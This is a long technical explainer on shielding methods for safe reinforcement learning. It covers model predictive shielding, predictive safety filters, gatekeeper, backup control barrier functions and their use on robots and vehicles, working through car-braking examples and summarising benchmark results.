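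Another problem is that the penalty covers only the first mistake. The shield stops the agent before it enters a dangerous situation, so the agent never practices getting out of one. Once the shield is removed, a single error can take the agent into states it never saw in training. The Snake experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced a penalty for an agent that will eventually run without protection. When the method overrules an action, a backup policy takes control, but in the training data the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The agent also loses all the reward it could have earned later, which gives it a strong reason to avoid being overruled.

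They prove that, under certain conditions on the intervention rule, the final policy has the following property when it runs alone:

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + *ε*.

*ε* is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified problem, and later failures count less toward the risk. The bound is useful only if training comes very close to the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns can be as high as 100. A policy that falls short by one point has *ε* = 1, and the bound then allows any risk up to 100%. In simulated robot tasks, the method did better than this bound alone would suggest. It had far fewer unsafe training runs than the standard methods Wagener and colleagues compared it with, and its policies could run safely without intervention.

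Some evidence also suggests that the way a shield is removed matters. Carr and colleagues phased out their shields gradually while the agents were still learning, and the agents stayed safe afterwards. In the Snake experiments, the shield was removed all at once and the agents had no further training. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so they don't prove that gradual removal kept the agents safe. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out a shield when it is overly cautious, for example when entering some of the states it forbids would be undesirable but not critical to safety.

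## How can a finite check keep an agent safe forever?

The lookahead shields described so far check whether the agent can avoid a violation for the next *H* steps, but not what happens afterwards. A shield can close this gap by also requiring that, after the action, the backup policy could bring the system, within the horizon, to a state where it can stay safe forever. For example, if a car can stop before it reaches an obstacle and nothing else on the road moves, it can stay parked safely, so the shield doesn't have to predict anything after the stop.

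The terminal safe set, *T*, must contain only safe states, and the backup policy must keep the system in *T* once it is there. A state is recoverable if the backup policy safely reaches *T* from it within the horizon. *T* can be small and simple. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that looking ahead during operation enlarges the region in which the system is provably safe.

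### A car and a wall

Suppose a car at position 8 is driving at a speed of 4 towards a wall at position 20, and every position below 20 is safe. At each step the car can raise or lower its speed by 1 or hold it, and its position then advances by the new speed. The backup policy brakes as hard as it can, and *T* contains every state in which the car stands still in front of the wall.

If the car accelerates, it reaches position 13 at speed 5. Braking from there would take it to 17 and then 20, so it would hit the wall on the second braking step. The shield therefore refuses the action. If the car holds its speed, it reaches position 12 at speed 4. Braking from there would take it to 15, 17 and 18, where it would stop, so the shield allows the action.

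In general, a car at position *p* with speed *v* covers another (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2 before it stops. With a long enough horizon, its state is therefore recoverable exactly when

*p* + *v*(*v* − 1)/2 < 20.

Suppose the learned policy keeps choosing to hold its speed. From position 12, this would take the car to 16, and braking from there would stop it at 22, so the shield brakes instead. Braking three times in a row brings the car to position 18 at speed 1. The car can then roll on to 19 and still stop there, so the shield lets the learned policy act again, even though the backup policy hasn't finished stopping the car.

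### The check, line by line

Bastani's method, called model predictive shielding, performs this check before every action:

1. Simulate the learned policy's action for one step, and call the resulting state *s*′.
2. If *s*′ is in *T*, play the learned policy's action.
3. If *s*′ is unsafe, play the backup policy's action.
4. Otherwise, simulate one step of the backup policy and repeat the two tests on the state it leads to.
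5. After testing *H* states without a decision, play the backup policy's action.

When the car at position 8 holds its speed, the shield tests five states. In the first four, the car is still moving, at positions 12, 15, 17 and 18. In the fifth, it is at rest at position 18, so a horizon of five is just long enough.

The agent defaults to the backup policy's action whenever the simulation doesn't reach *T*. Bastani notes that a designer can therefore add a time limit and treat a late result as a failed check. Unlike the Snake agent, the system then doesn't need a separate safe way to wait, as long as the backup policy's action is ready in time.

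### Why recoverable states lead only to recoverable states

Let *R*(*H*) be the set of states from which the backup policy reaches *T* in at most *H* − 1 steps without a violation. The bound is *H* − 1 because the proposed action uses the first of the *H* steps. Suppose the current state *s* is in *R*(*H*).

- If the shield accepts the learned policy's action, the next state has just passed the check, so it is in *R*(*H*).
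- If the shield refuses the action, the backup policy acts. It can reach *T* from *s* in some number of steps *t*, where *t* is at most *H* − 1. If *t* is at least 1, then after this step the backup policy needs only *t* − 1 more, so the next state is in *R*(*H*). If *t* is 0, then *s* is already in *T* and the backup policy keeps the system there. Every state in *T* is also in *R*(*H*).

In both cases the next state is recoverable. By induction, an agent that starts in a recoverable state visits only recoverable states, which are all safe. The backup policy can therefore always supply a safe action, a property called recursive feasibility.

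The proof holds for any learned policy, including a badly trained neural network or one that is still learning, because the shield simulates each proposed action before the system carries it out. It would also hold if a person proposed the actions.

### What happens when the horizon is too short

The recoverable sets grow with the horizon:

*T* = *R*(1) ⊆ *R*(2) ⊆ *R*(3) ⊆ … ⊆ *W*.

Unlike the sets *V*(*k*), they approach the winning region *W* from inside, so a short horizon excludes some safe states but never includes a dead end. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a related method, where a backup horizon of zero leaves only the terminal set and a longer one enlarges the safe region.

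For the car at position 8 with speed 4, the two kinds of shield make these decisions:

| Horizon *H* | Does plain lookahead allow accelerating? | Does model predictive shielding allow accelerating? | Does model predictive shielding allow holding speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 or 4 | No | No | No |
| 5 or more | No | No | Yes |

With a horizon of 2, plain lookahead lets the car accelerate because it would still be safe at position 13 and, after braking, at position 17. By then the car can no longer avoid the wall. Model predictive shielding with the same horizon does not even let the car hold its speed, because two steps are too few to simulate a complete stop.

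The shorter horizon lowers the car's top speed. A car at speed *v* needs *v* steps to stop, so a car that starts from rest under this shield cannot go faster than *H* − 1. With a horizon of 4 its top speed is 3, and with a horizon of 1 it never moves.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof relies on Bastani's assumption that the model is exact and deterministic, and near the limit a small error can break the safety guarantee. If the car is at position 12 with speed 4 and its brakes fail for one step, it reaches position 16 still at speed 4 and can't stop before 22. For uncertain dynamics, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires only that a state be recoverable with high probability.

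Bastani also assumes exact perception. The robot has to know where the obstacles are whenever the shield runs its check, though it doesn't need a map of them before it sets off. If the car is travelling at speed 4 and its sensors detect the wall only from position 15, it will crash, since braking takes it to 18 and then 20. One way to prevent this is to treat any space the sensors can't detect as an obstacle.

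Finally, the agent must start in a recoverable state. Bastani assumes that it starts in *T*, for example, standing still. If it starts in an unrecoverable state, the backup policy may still keep it safe, but the proof no longer applies.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that in navigation the terminal set *T* depends on the obstacles, so a set computed in advance for one environment may not be valid in another. The robot then has to construct a valid set while it is running. This is easy for a car among fixed walls, because it can stay in any free spot where it comes to rest. If other vehicles are moving, standing still may not be safe, and *T* would have to exclude any spot that another vehicle could drive into.

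### Finding a place to stay

Many systems have states in which they can remain at rest. A safe state *x* is a rest state if some action *u* leaves it unchanged, so *f*(*x*, *u*) = *x*, where *f* gives the next state. Bastani's examples include a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. Whether a system can stay in such a state forever depends on what the model includes. If the quadcopter's battery level is part of the state, hovering changes the state at every step, so only a landed quadcopter is at rest.

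A pole on a cart is balanced when it is exactly upright and nothing is moving, but the slightest push will tip it over. A terminal set containing only that state would be useless, because the system would almost never be exactly in it. The designer needs a region around the balance point and a controller that keeps the system inside it.

Bastani uses a standard controller, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Let *x* now stand for the deviation from the balance point. The designer approximates the dynamics near that point with a linear formula, *Ax* + *Bu*, and chooses a penalty for being away from balance and for using large actions, *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*. The policy with the lowest total penalty is then linear, *u* = *Kx*, and its total future penalty has the form *J*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*. A computer can calculate *K* and *P* efficiently.

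*J* behaves rather like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. As long as *J* never increases, a system that starts in the region where *J*(*x*) ≤ *ε* stays there. Engineers call a function with this property a Lyapunov function. *J* falls everywhere under the linear approximation, but under the real dynamics it may fall only close to the balance point. The designer therefore looks for the largest *ε* for which *J* never increases inside the region and every state in the region is safe.

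*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives an example with one variable. Suppose *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *x*³. The first term pulls *x* towards zero and dominates between −1 and 1, while outside that range the second term dominates and drives *x* away. The Lyapunov function *V*(*x*) = *x*²/2 changes at the rate −*x*² + *x*⁴, which is never positive when *x* is between −1 and 1, so a system that starts in this range stays in it.

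With one variable, a graph is enough to check this. The cart and pole have four, and the designer has to prove an inequality for every point in a four-dimensional region. The usual method introduces a multiplier *λ*(*x*) that is never negative, and looks for one that satisfies

−(rate of change of *V*) + *λ*(*x*) · (*V*(*x*) − *ε*) ≥ 0 for all *x*.

Inside the region, *V*(*x*) − *ε* is zero or negative, so the second term can't help satisfy the inequality. The first term must therefore be at least zero, which means *V* doesn't increase.

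Checking whether a polynomial is never negative is intractable in general. Sum-of-squares optimisation replaces this with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, that the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials. Such a sum obviously can't be negative. In Tedrake's example, the multiplier *λ*(*x*) = 2*x*² turns the left-hand side into

*x*² − *x*⁴ + 2*x*² · (*x*²/2 − *ε*) = (1 − 2*ε*)*x*².

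This is a square whenever *ε* is at most 1/2. The largest region the method can certify is therefore the range from −1 to 1, which is also the right answer.

Bastani applies the same method to systems that move in steps, adding inequalities to ensure that the region contains only safe states. Any region the method certifies is valid, but it may be smaller than necessary because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The method also requires polynomial dynamics. The dynamics of a cart and pole aren't polynomial, so Bastani uses a very accurate polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee then doesn't hold.

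The proof also has a gap for systems with many balance points. The pole can balance wherever the cart is, and Bastani's controller steers towards the closest balance point at each step. The proof assumes that a state in *T* always lies in the region around the closest balance point. This may not be true, because each region is an ellipsoid that can be tilted, so a state can lie inside one region but nearer to the centre of another. A designer could close the gap by making the controller keep to one balance point until the learned policy takes over again.

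### Why the recovery policy can be learned

Bastani's backup policy combines a recovery policy, which is meant to bring the system into *T*, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy slows the robot down until it is standing, and the equilibrium policy keeps it upright. Tedrake's notes describe a similar pair of controllers for a pole that starts out hanging down. The first swings the pole up by giving it the right amount of energy but can't hold it upright, so the LQR controller takes over at the top.

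Only the equilibrium policy needs a safety proof. The shield simulates the recovery policy each time before relying on it, so if that policy would drop the pole from some state, the shield detects this and blocks the action that leads there. A poor recovery policy shrinks the recoverable set and slows the agent, but doesn't make it less safe.

For a car, the recovery policy may simply be full braking. Where there is no obvious choice, Bastani trains a recovery policy by reinforcement learning. Training starts from safe states that the learned policy reaches after a random number of steps, up to the horizon. The recovery policy gets a reward for being in *T* or for getting closer to the nearest rest state.

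The recovery policy must behave in operation exactly as it did in the simulation. If it chose actions at random, a successful simulation wouldn't guarantee a successful recovery. Retraining it during operation is also risky, because the new version may not be able to recover from a state that the old one could. The shield would have to keep the old version until the new one had passed the check from the current state.

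### The cart-pole test

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart and pole. The agent controls the cart's acceleration and should move it to the right at a set speed, while the pole must stay within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The learned policy and the recovery policy were both small neural networks, trained on runs of 200 steps. The shield had a horizon of 100.

Bastani compared the shielded agent with the learned policy alone and with a shield that had no recovery policy. In the first test, where runs were as long as in training, all three agents were completely safe. The learned policy travelled furthest, followed by the shielded agent. The agent without a recovery policy hardly moved, because its shield allowed only actions that kept the system inside *T*.

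In the second test, runs lasted 1,000 steps, five times as long as in training. Both shielded agents remained completely safe. The learned policy still covered a good distance, but its safety score fell to nearly zero. Training gave it no reason to avoid states from which the pole would fall after step 200, which may explain the failure.

The paper defines the safety score as the probability that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. This definition doesn't fit the results, since a policy that is safe for the first 200 of 1,000 steps should score at least 20%. The score may instead be the share of runs without any violation. Under either definition, the learned policy did badly in long runs and the shielded one had no violations.

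The shielded agent scored perfectly, as the theory predicts when the shield's model matches the system, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works with an inaccurate model. But it shows that a policy can pass every test at the length it was trained for and fail soon afterwards, and that a 100-step check can prevent this for as long as the run lasts.

### Planning a new backup at every step

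Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup policy, whereas a predictive safety filter searches for the best backup plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced these filters for linear systems in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) and extended them to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). The approach builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

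Let *u*_L be the learned policy's action. The filter looks for a plan of *H* actions, *u*₀ to *u*_{*H*−1}, that makes the difference between *u*₀ and *u*_L as small as possible, subject to these conditions:

- each state follows from the one before, *x*_{*i*+1} = *f*(*x*_*i*, *u*_*i*), starting from the current state *x*₀
- every state is safe and every action is within the system's limits
- the last state, *x*_*H*, is in *T*.

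The system carries out *u*₀, and the filter then solves the problem again. If some valid plan begins with the learned policy's action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as it can.

The braking car shows how this differs from a fixed backup policy. Suppose the car can change its speed by up to 1 per step. If it accelerates by *a* at position 8 and then brakes fully, it stops at position 18 + 5*a*. A filter with a horizon of at least six steps would therefore let the car accelerate by almost 0.4, to a speed of nearly 4.4. By contrast, when the learned policy proposes accelerating by 1, model predictive shielding switches to the backup policy and brakes to a speed of 3.

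The planning horizon can be fairly short because the plan only has to reach safety, not perform the task well. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give the example of a self-driving car. A short plan is enough to check that the car can brake to a low speed, but a comfortable ride requires planning much further ahead.

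They also give a short proof that the filter never runs out of valid plans, for the case in which the model is exact. Suppose the filter has found a plan

*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*_{*H*−1},

which leads through the states *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_*H*, and the system has carried out *u*₀. It is now in *x*₁, as predicted. Let *κ* be the controller that keeps the system in *T*. Then

*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*_{*H*−1}, *κ*(*x*_*H*)

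is a valid plan for the new state. It passes through the same safe states as before and reaches *x*_*H* in *T*. The added action keeps the system in *T*, so the new plan also ends there. A valid plan now therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next step, and by induction at every later one.

For the car at position 8, one valid plan is to hold speed once and then brake four times. After the first step, the four braking actions remain, and staying parked is added to the end. Without a terminal set, there might be no safe action to add, which is where the induction failed for plain lookahead.

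The proof shows that a valid plan exists, but a solver still has to find one before the next action is due. Schoellig and colleagues explain that this is a quadratic program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem, when the dynamics are linear and the limits are given by linear inequalities. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck on a poor solution or fail to find a valid one. They describe model predictive shielding as a variant of the filter that replaces the optimisation with a simulation.

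The filter can guard against solver failures by storing its last valid plan. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic system, the unused part of such a plan can serve as a backup for up to *H* steps, after which the terminal controller takes over. If the solver were late, the agent would then lose some performance but remain safe.

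### Terminal sets that the system may leave

The proof requires that the system can stay in *T*, but Wabersich and Zeilinger show that it is enough to know a controller that keeps the system safe forever once it has reached *T*, even if the system sometimes leaves *T* again.

They use such a set to teach a simulated pendulum to swing up without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller switches the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still rising will leave this set but soon swing back.

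With a set like this, the filter may find a valid plan at one step and none at the next. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's method, the filter then shortens the horizon by one step each time the full problem has no solution. The rest of the last valid plan always solves the shorter problem. If the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. Once the full problem has a solution again, the filter returns to the full horizon.

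In the pendulum experiment, the filter planned 20 steps ahead and ran in real time. The agent learned the swing-up in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, without breaking the limits, whereas the same learning policy broke them without the filter. The filter corrected fewer actions as its model of the pendulum improved.

For linear systems, the filter can also enlarge its terminal set during operation. Any state from which it has found a valid plan is safe and can be added to the set. If the optimisation problem is convex, every state between two such states can be added too. For example, averaging the two plans action by action gives a valid plan for the state halfway between them. In a simulation of a weight on a damped spring, Wabersich and Zeilinger started with a small set around the resting position and a horizon of ten steps. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered a large part of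 the state space.

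## How much performance does a backup policy cost, and how can it be won back?

A shield that relies on a backup policy can slow an agent down or keep it from finishing its task. Suppose a car on a motorway is about to pass a lorry in the next lane. The car's backup policy is to cross that lane and stop on the hard shoulder. This is safe if the car starts now or waits at least four seconds, but if it starts in one, two or three seconds, it will hit the lorry. The car's own lane is empty, so it could safely drive on. But with one-second steps, model predictive shielding tests the backup policy only from the state one second ahead. The test fails, so the shield makes the car pull over immediately.

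Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The check tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work after the next step, not whether the learned policy would stay safe by itself. The agent can therefore lose time even when it is not in danger.

A poor backup policy increases the performance loss because it can recover from fewer states. If the backup policy for the car facing a wall brakes at half strength, the car needs twice the distance to stop. At any given distance from the wall, the shield must therefore limit the car to about 71% of the speed that full braking would allow.

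A good backup policy can make this part of the performance loss very small. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compared the recoverable states of a simulated car in a lane with a close approximation of the winning region. Their first backup policy steered the car back towards the centre of the lane at a set speed, and its recoverable set was clearly smaller than the winning region. When they made the policy steer harder and slow the car to a standstill, the two sets became almost identical.

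### Searching for a later switch

In the motorway example, the car does have a safe plan, which is to drive on for four seconds and then pull over. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, introduced a method that looks for such plans:

1. Simulate the learned policy for a time *t*, and then the backup policy until it should have reached the terminal safe set.
2. Call the plan valid if every state along it is safe and it ends in the terminal safe set.
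3. Start with the longest *t* allowed, and try shorter times until a plan is valid.
4. Commit to that plan. If no plan is valid, continue with the one committed to earlier.

The agent always follows a committed plan, and every committed plan is safe forever, so the agent stays safe as long as it starts with a valid plan. With a ten-second lookahead on the motorway, gatekeeper finds that the car can drive on for ten seconds and then pull over, so the car stays in its lane.

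While the lorry is alongside, however, the car can't use its backup policy, so its safety depends on the learned policy acting as it did in the simulation. Model predictive shielding works even if the learned policy changes at every step, because it lets the agent enter only recoverable states. With gatekeeper, the shield has to store the planned actions of an agent that is still learning, in case a later search fails. The model also has to predict the lorry's movements for longer.

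Kim and colleagues describe a slightly different version that switches to the backup policy as soon as a search fails. This makes no difference with an exact model and a fixed learned policy, because the rest of the old plan is still valid and the search will find it. But if the learned policy has changed in the meantime, this version could steer the car into the lorry.

### Model predictive shielding as a special case

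Let *D* be the set of switching times that gatekeeper tries. In a state *s*, gatekeeper keeps the learned policy if the plan for some positive *t* in *D* is valid, and otherwise uses the backup policy.

If *D* contains only the length of a single step, the shield keeps the learned policy exactly when one step of that policy, followed by the backup policy, is safe and ends in the terminal safe set. Model predictive shielding makes the same check and also uses the backup policy when the check fails, so it is gatekeeper with one switching time.

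Adding times to *D* can't invalidate a plan that was valid before. As long as *D* includes the single step, gatekeeper keeps the learned policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in others.

The proof compares the two shields in one state at a time. Over a whole run, the shields lead the agent to different states, so the result doesn't guarantee that gatekeeper earns more reward.

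### What a later switch gained in flight simulations

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to trace the edge of a spreading wildfire from 100 metres away at 15 metres per second. The backup policy was to fly directly away from the fire faster than it could spread, which required the designer to know the fire's maximum speed. The terminal safe set therefore moved outwards with the fire.

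The helicopter entered the fire three times without a shield but never with gatekeeper, under which it averaged 108 metres from the fire at 14.9 metres per second. Continuously blending the planner's commands with those of the backup policy was also safe, but the helicopter then averaged 240 metres from the fire at 10.1 metres per second. Gatekeeper's search tried up to ten switching times and took a median of 3.4 milliseconds.

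Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, added a limit on the lost performance that the agent can compute as it runs. The designer chooses a cost for departing from the original plan. This cost is zero until the switch, and no safe plan can have a cost below zero. The loss compared with the best safe plan is therefore at most

the total cost between the switch and the end of the planning period.

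For example, if each second off the plan adds a penalty of 1 and the agent switches after seven of ten seconds, the loss is at most 3. It may be much less, because the best safe plan might also have to depart from the original. The shield can also choose the switching time with the lowest penalty instead of the latest one.

They applied this version to three simulated aircraft flying in formation through 24 danger zones. The backup policy was to join the leader's path, which had taken about 13 seconds to plan in advance. gatekeeper then needed 3.6 seconds of computation for the whole flight, compared with 303 seconds for a general trajectory optimiser, and was the only method tested without violations. However, the model ignored collisions between the aircraft, which is a serious omission when they all retreat to the same path.

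### Adjusting the action instead of replacing it

A backup control barrier function changes the learned policy's action only as much as necessary. It gives each state a number *h*, which is zero or more if the state is recoverable and negative otherwise.

Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a braking vehicle. Suppose the car facing the wall at position 20 is at position *p* with speed *v* and can now choose any acceleration *u* between −1 and 1. In continuous time, full braking takes it another *v*²/2, so the space left over is

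*h* = 20 − *p* − *v*²/2.

The shield picks the acceleration closest to the one the learned policy wants, subject to the condition

(rate of change of *h*) + *α* · *h* ≥ 0,

where *α* is a positive number chosen by the designer. The margin *h* may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

At position 8 and speed 4, the margin is 4 and changes at the rate −4 − 4*u*. With *α* = 1, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0. If the learned policy outputs a positive acceleration, the shield holds the car's speed constant instead of braking. With *α* = 2, the condition is *u* ≤ 1 and the shield doesn't interfere.

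Full braking leaves *h* unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition and the shield always has a solution. Chen and colleagues prove the same for other systems, provided the backup policy keeps the system in the terminal safe set and the designer chooses *α* suitably.

Most systems have no simple formula for *h*, so the shield simulates the backup policy and uses the smallest safety margin along its path. It imposes the condition at a sample of points on the path, which requires calculating how changing the current state would shift each point. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program. In Chen and colleagues' tests, simulation and optimisation together took about 5 milliseconds for a car model with three variables and 33 milliseconds for a quadrotor model with 16.

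This method makes smoother corrections but still keeps the agent inside the recoverable set, so the car on the motorway couldn't pass the lorry, because the states alongside it aren't recoverable. Kim and colleagues prove that, except at boundary points, gatekeeper doesn't override the learned policy where the barrier function wouldn't. If the barrier function doesn't override the learned policy anywhere near the current state, the policy can run for a short time and still be in a recoverable state, which gives gatekeeper a valid switching time. That time may be so short that a search that tries only whole steps could miss it.

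### A hallway and a highway

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a robot has to travel down a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears at the start after each pass. The backup policy takes the robot to a pocket in the side wall, where it waits.

In the second scenario, a car drives along a clear lane on a five-lane road. Its backup policy is to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle is moving in the lane between them.

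The table shows averages over five trials per scenario with random starting conditions. The bracketed figures in the last column are for a version of gatekeeper that tests the switching times in parallel.

| Scenario | Method | Time the original controller was kept | Reached the goal? | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 |
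| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 (1.30) |
| Highway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 (2.97) |

In the hallway, the first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but made no progress. With gatekeeper, the robot hid during the first pass, then left the pocket as soon as the search, which looked up to ten seconds ahead, found a valid plan with a later switch.

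On the highway, gatekeeper never intervened, so the car would have driven the same way with no shield. That scenario tests whether a shield can avoid interfering needlessly, but not how well it handles danger.

The trials show that a one-step check can stop an agent from ever finishing its task, but not how often this happens. Each scenario had only one arrangement of obstacles, and even a method that succeeds in all five trials could have a failure rate of up to 45% (at the 95% confidence level). The scenarios also illustrate the very weakness that gatekeeper addresses, and Panagou co-authored both the method and the comparison. The original controllers were hand-designed, so the trials didn't test a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which might behave less predictably over ten seconds.

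### Planning a recovery that earns reward

A shield can also reduce the loss by choosing a better action after it has overruled the learned policy. If a robot is heading for an obstacle, braking to a halt is safe, but steering around the obstacle would also bring it closer to its goal. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference recovery regret. In a state *s* where the shield intervenes, it is

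*V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, backup action),

where *V*\*(*s*) is the highest return the agent can get from *s*, and *Q*\* is the highest return it can get after first taking the backup action. The recovery regret of a policy is the average over the states it visits, counting states without an intervention as zero.

Their method keeps the usual check, but when the check fails, a planner looks for *n* + 1 actions that maximise

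Σ *γ*^*i* · *R*(*s*_*i*, *a*_*i*) + *γ*^*n* · *Q*(*s*_*n*, *a*_*n*).

The sum adds the rewards *R* along the plan from *i* = 0 to *n* − 1, discounted by a factor *γ* per step. The last term is the agent's learned estimate of the return after the plan ends, which helps the planner account for distant rewards. The plan may pass only through recoverable states.

The agent takes the first action and then repeats the procedure. That action leads to a recoverable state, so the original safety proof still holds. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy acts as before.

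The planner also helps with training. The learning algorithm records a large penalty for the rejected action, along with what the planner did instead and the reward that followed. The agent can therefore learn a good alternative to the rejected action, and its better estimates of *Q* then improve the planner.

### How far the regret result goes

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the regret shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer. Let *B* be the largest error in the learned *Q* among states *n* steps away, and let *ε*_*m* be the amount by which a planner with *m* samples falls short of the best plan. The regret in a single state is then at most

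2*B* · *γ*^*n* + *ε*_*m*.

The factor of 2 arises because the learned *Q* may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one, each by up to *B* · *γ*^*n*. The proof assumes a planner for which *ε*_*m* goes to zero as *m* grows. In that limit, the average regret depends on what else holds:

- If the learned *Q* is within *ε* of the true values everywhere, the regret is of order *ε* · *γ*^*n*.
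- If rewards are bounded, the learned *Q* is continuous, and the states and actions together form a closed and bounded set, it is of order *γ*^*n*.
- If the set of states is unbounded, it is of order *n* · *γ*^*n*, provided that the starting states, the actions and the distance covered in one step are bounded, and that neither *Q* nor *Q*\* changes faster than some fixed rate.

The exponential decrease can be slow. With *γ* = 0.99, the factor *γ*^*n* falls by only 5% over a five-step plan and takes 69 steps to halve. For short plans, the result therefore depends mostly on how accurate the learned *Q* is.

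The proof also compares the planner's choice with the best sequence of actions without checking that this sequence stays within recoverable states. On the motorway, the best choice is to drive past the lorry, but the planner is not allowed to choose it. The result holds if "best" means best among the plans the planner is allowed to choose. Looking further ahead therefore cannot win back performance lost because the recoverable set is too small.

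### Thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method with *n* = 5 on five tasks with a fixed environment and eight with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. One type of agent can accelerate in any direction, and the other drives on two wheels. The table compares the results of ordinary model predictive shielding (MPS) and the dynamic version (DMPS) on five of the tasks, averaged over five training runs.

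| Task and agent | Interventions per episode, MPS | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate, any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick gates, any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

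Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic version intervened about 21 times per episode, 76% less often than the ordinary version, which intervened about 90 times. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match its table.) The mean return was 11.9 with the dynamic version and 7.3 with the ordinary one.

Interventions fell most for the agent that can accelerate in any direction, in the task with two thick gates. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the ordinary shield overruled this agent in nearly half of the steps or more. Each time the agent tried to enter the first gate, the backup policy pushed it out, and most of the trained agents never got through. In many tasks, interventions became more frequent during training because the agent explored less and headed straight for the goal.

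In three of the five tasks with a fixed environment, agents earned about the same return with the dynamic shield as with the ordinary one. In the other two, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle stood to the side, the dynamic shield raised the return from 8.6 to 32.7, although results with the ordinary shield varied widely between runs. When the obstacle stood between the start and the goal, the return rose from −1.8 to 20.2. Neither shield intervened in the final tests of these two tasks, so the gain came from what the agents learned during training. With the obstacle in the way, two methods without a shield earned returns of 33 and 34, but one violated the safety rule about once per episode and the other about six times.

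The method needs an exact, deterministic model, and planning took 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened. Banerjee and colleagues attribute some of that time to unoptimised, single-threaded Python code. A step of model predictive shielding in the hallway took about 1/300 as long, although the tasks and computers differed. An agent that has to act many times a second would need a much faster planner.

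### Choosing among safe actions on a grid

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents in small, discrete environments. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that stores an estimated return for every state and action in a table. It builds a model of the environment and also trains on steps simulated in that model.

The table can mislead an agent when the environment changes after training. If someone blocks the agent's learned route, an ordinary shield stops the agent at the obstacle. Moving forward still has the highest rating in the table, so the agent keeps trying and the shield keeps stopping it.

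The predictive shield checks whether the agent's preferred actions would be safe over the next *N* + 1 steps. If not, it does the following:

1. Copy the part of the table that covers the states within reach.
2. Practise in the model from those states, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one, and update the copy with the results.
3. Choose the action with the highest estimated return in the copy, or occasionally a random one to avoid getting stuck in a loop.
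4. Check that action, and replace it if it is unsafe.

The agent learns from the practice steps what its options are worth with the shield on, so it can find a way around the obstacle without being retrained. The lookahead only improves performance; safety doesn't depend on *N*, because Jin and colleagues assume that a separate controller already identifies the safe actions in every state. The estimates converge to the best values under the shield if the model is complete, the environment doesn't change, the learning settings are suitable and *N* is large enough to cover every state the agent can reach. On a large map, an *N* that large would remove most of the saving from looking only a few steps ahead.

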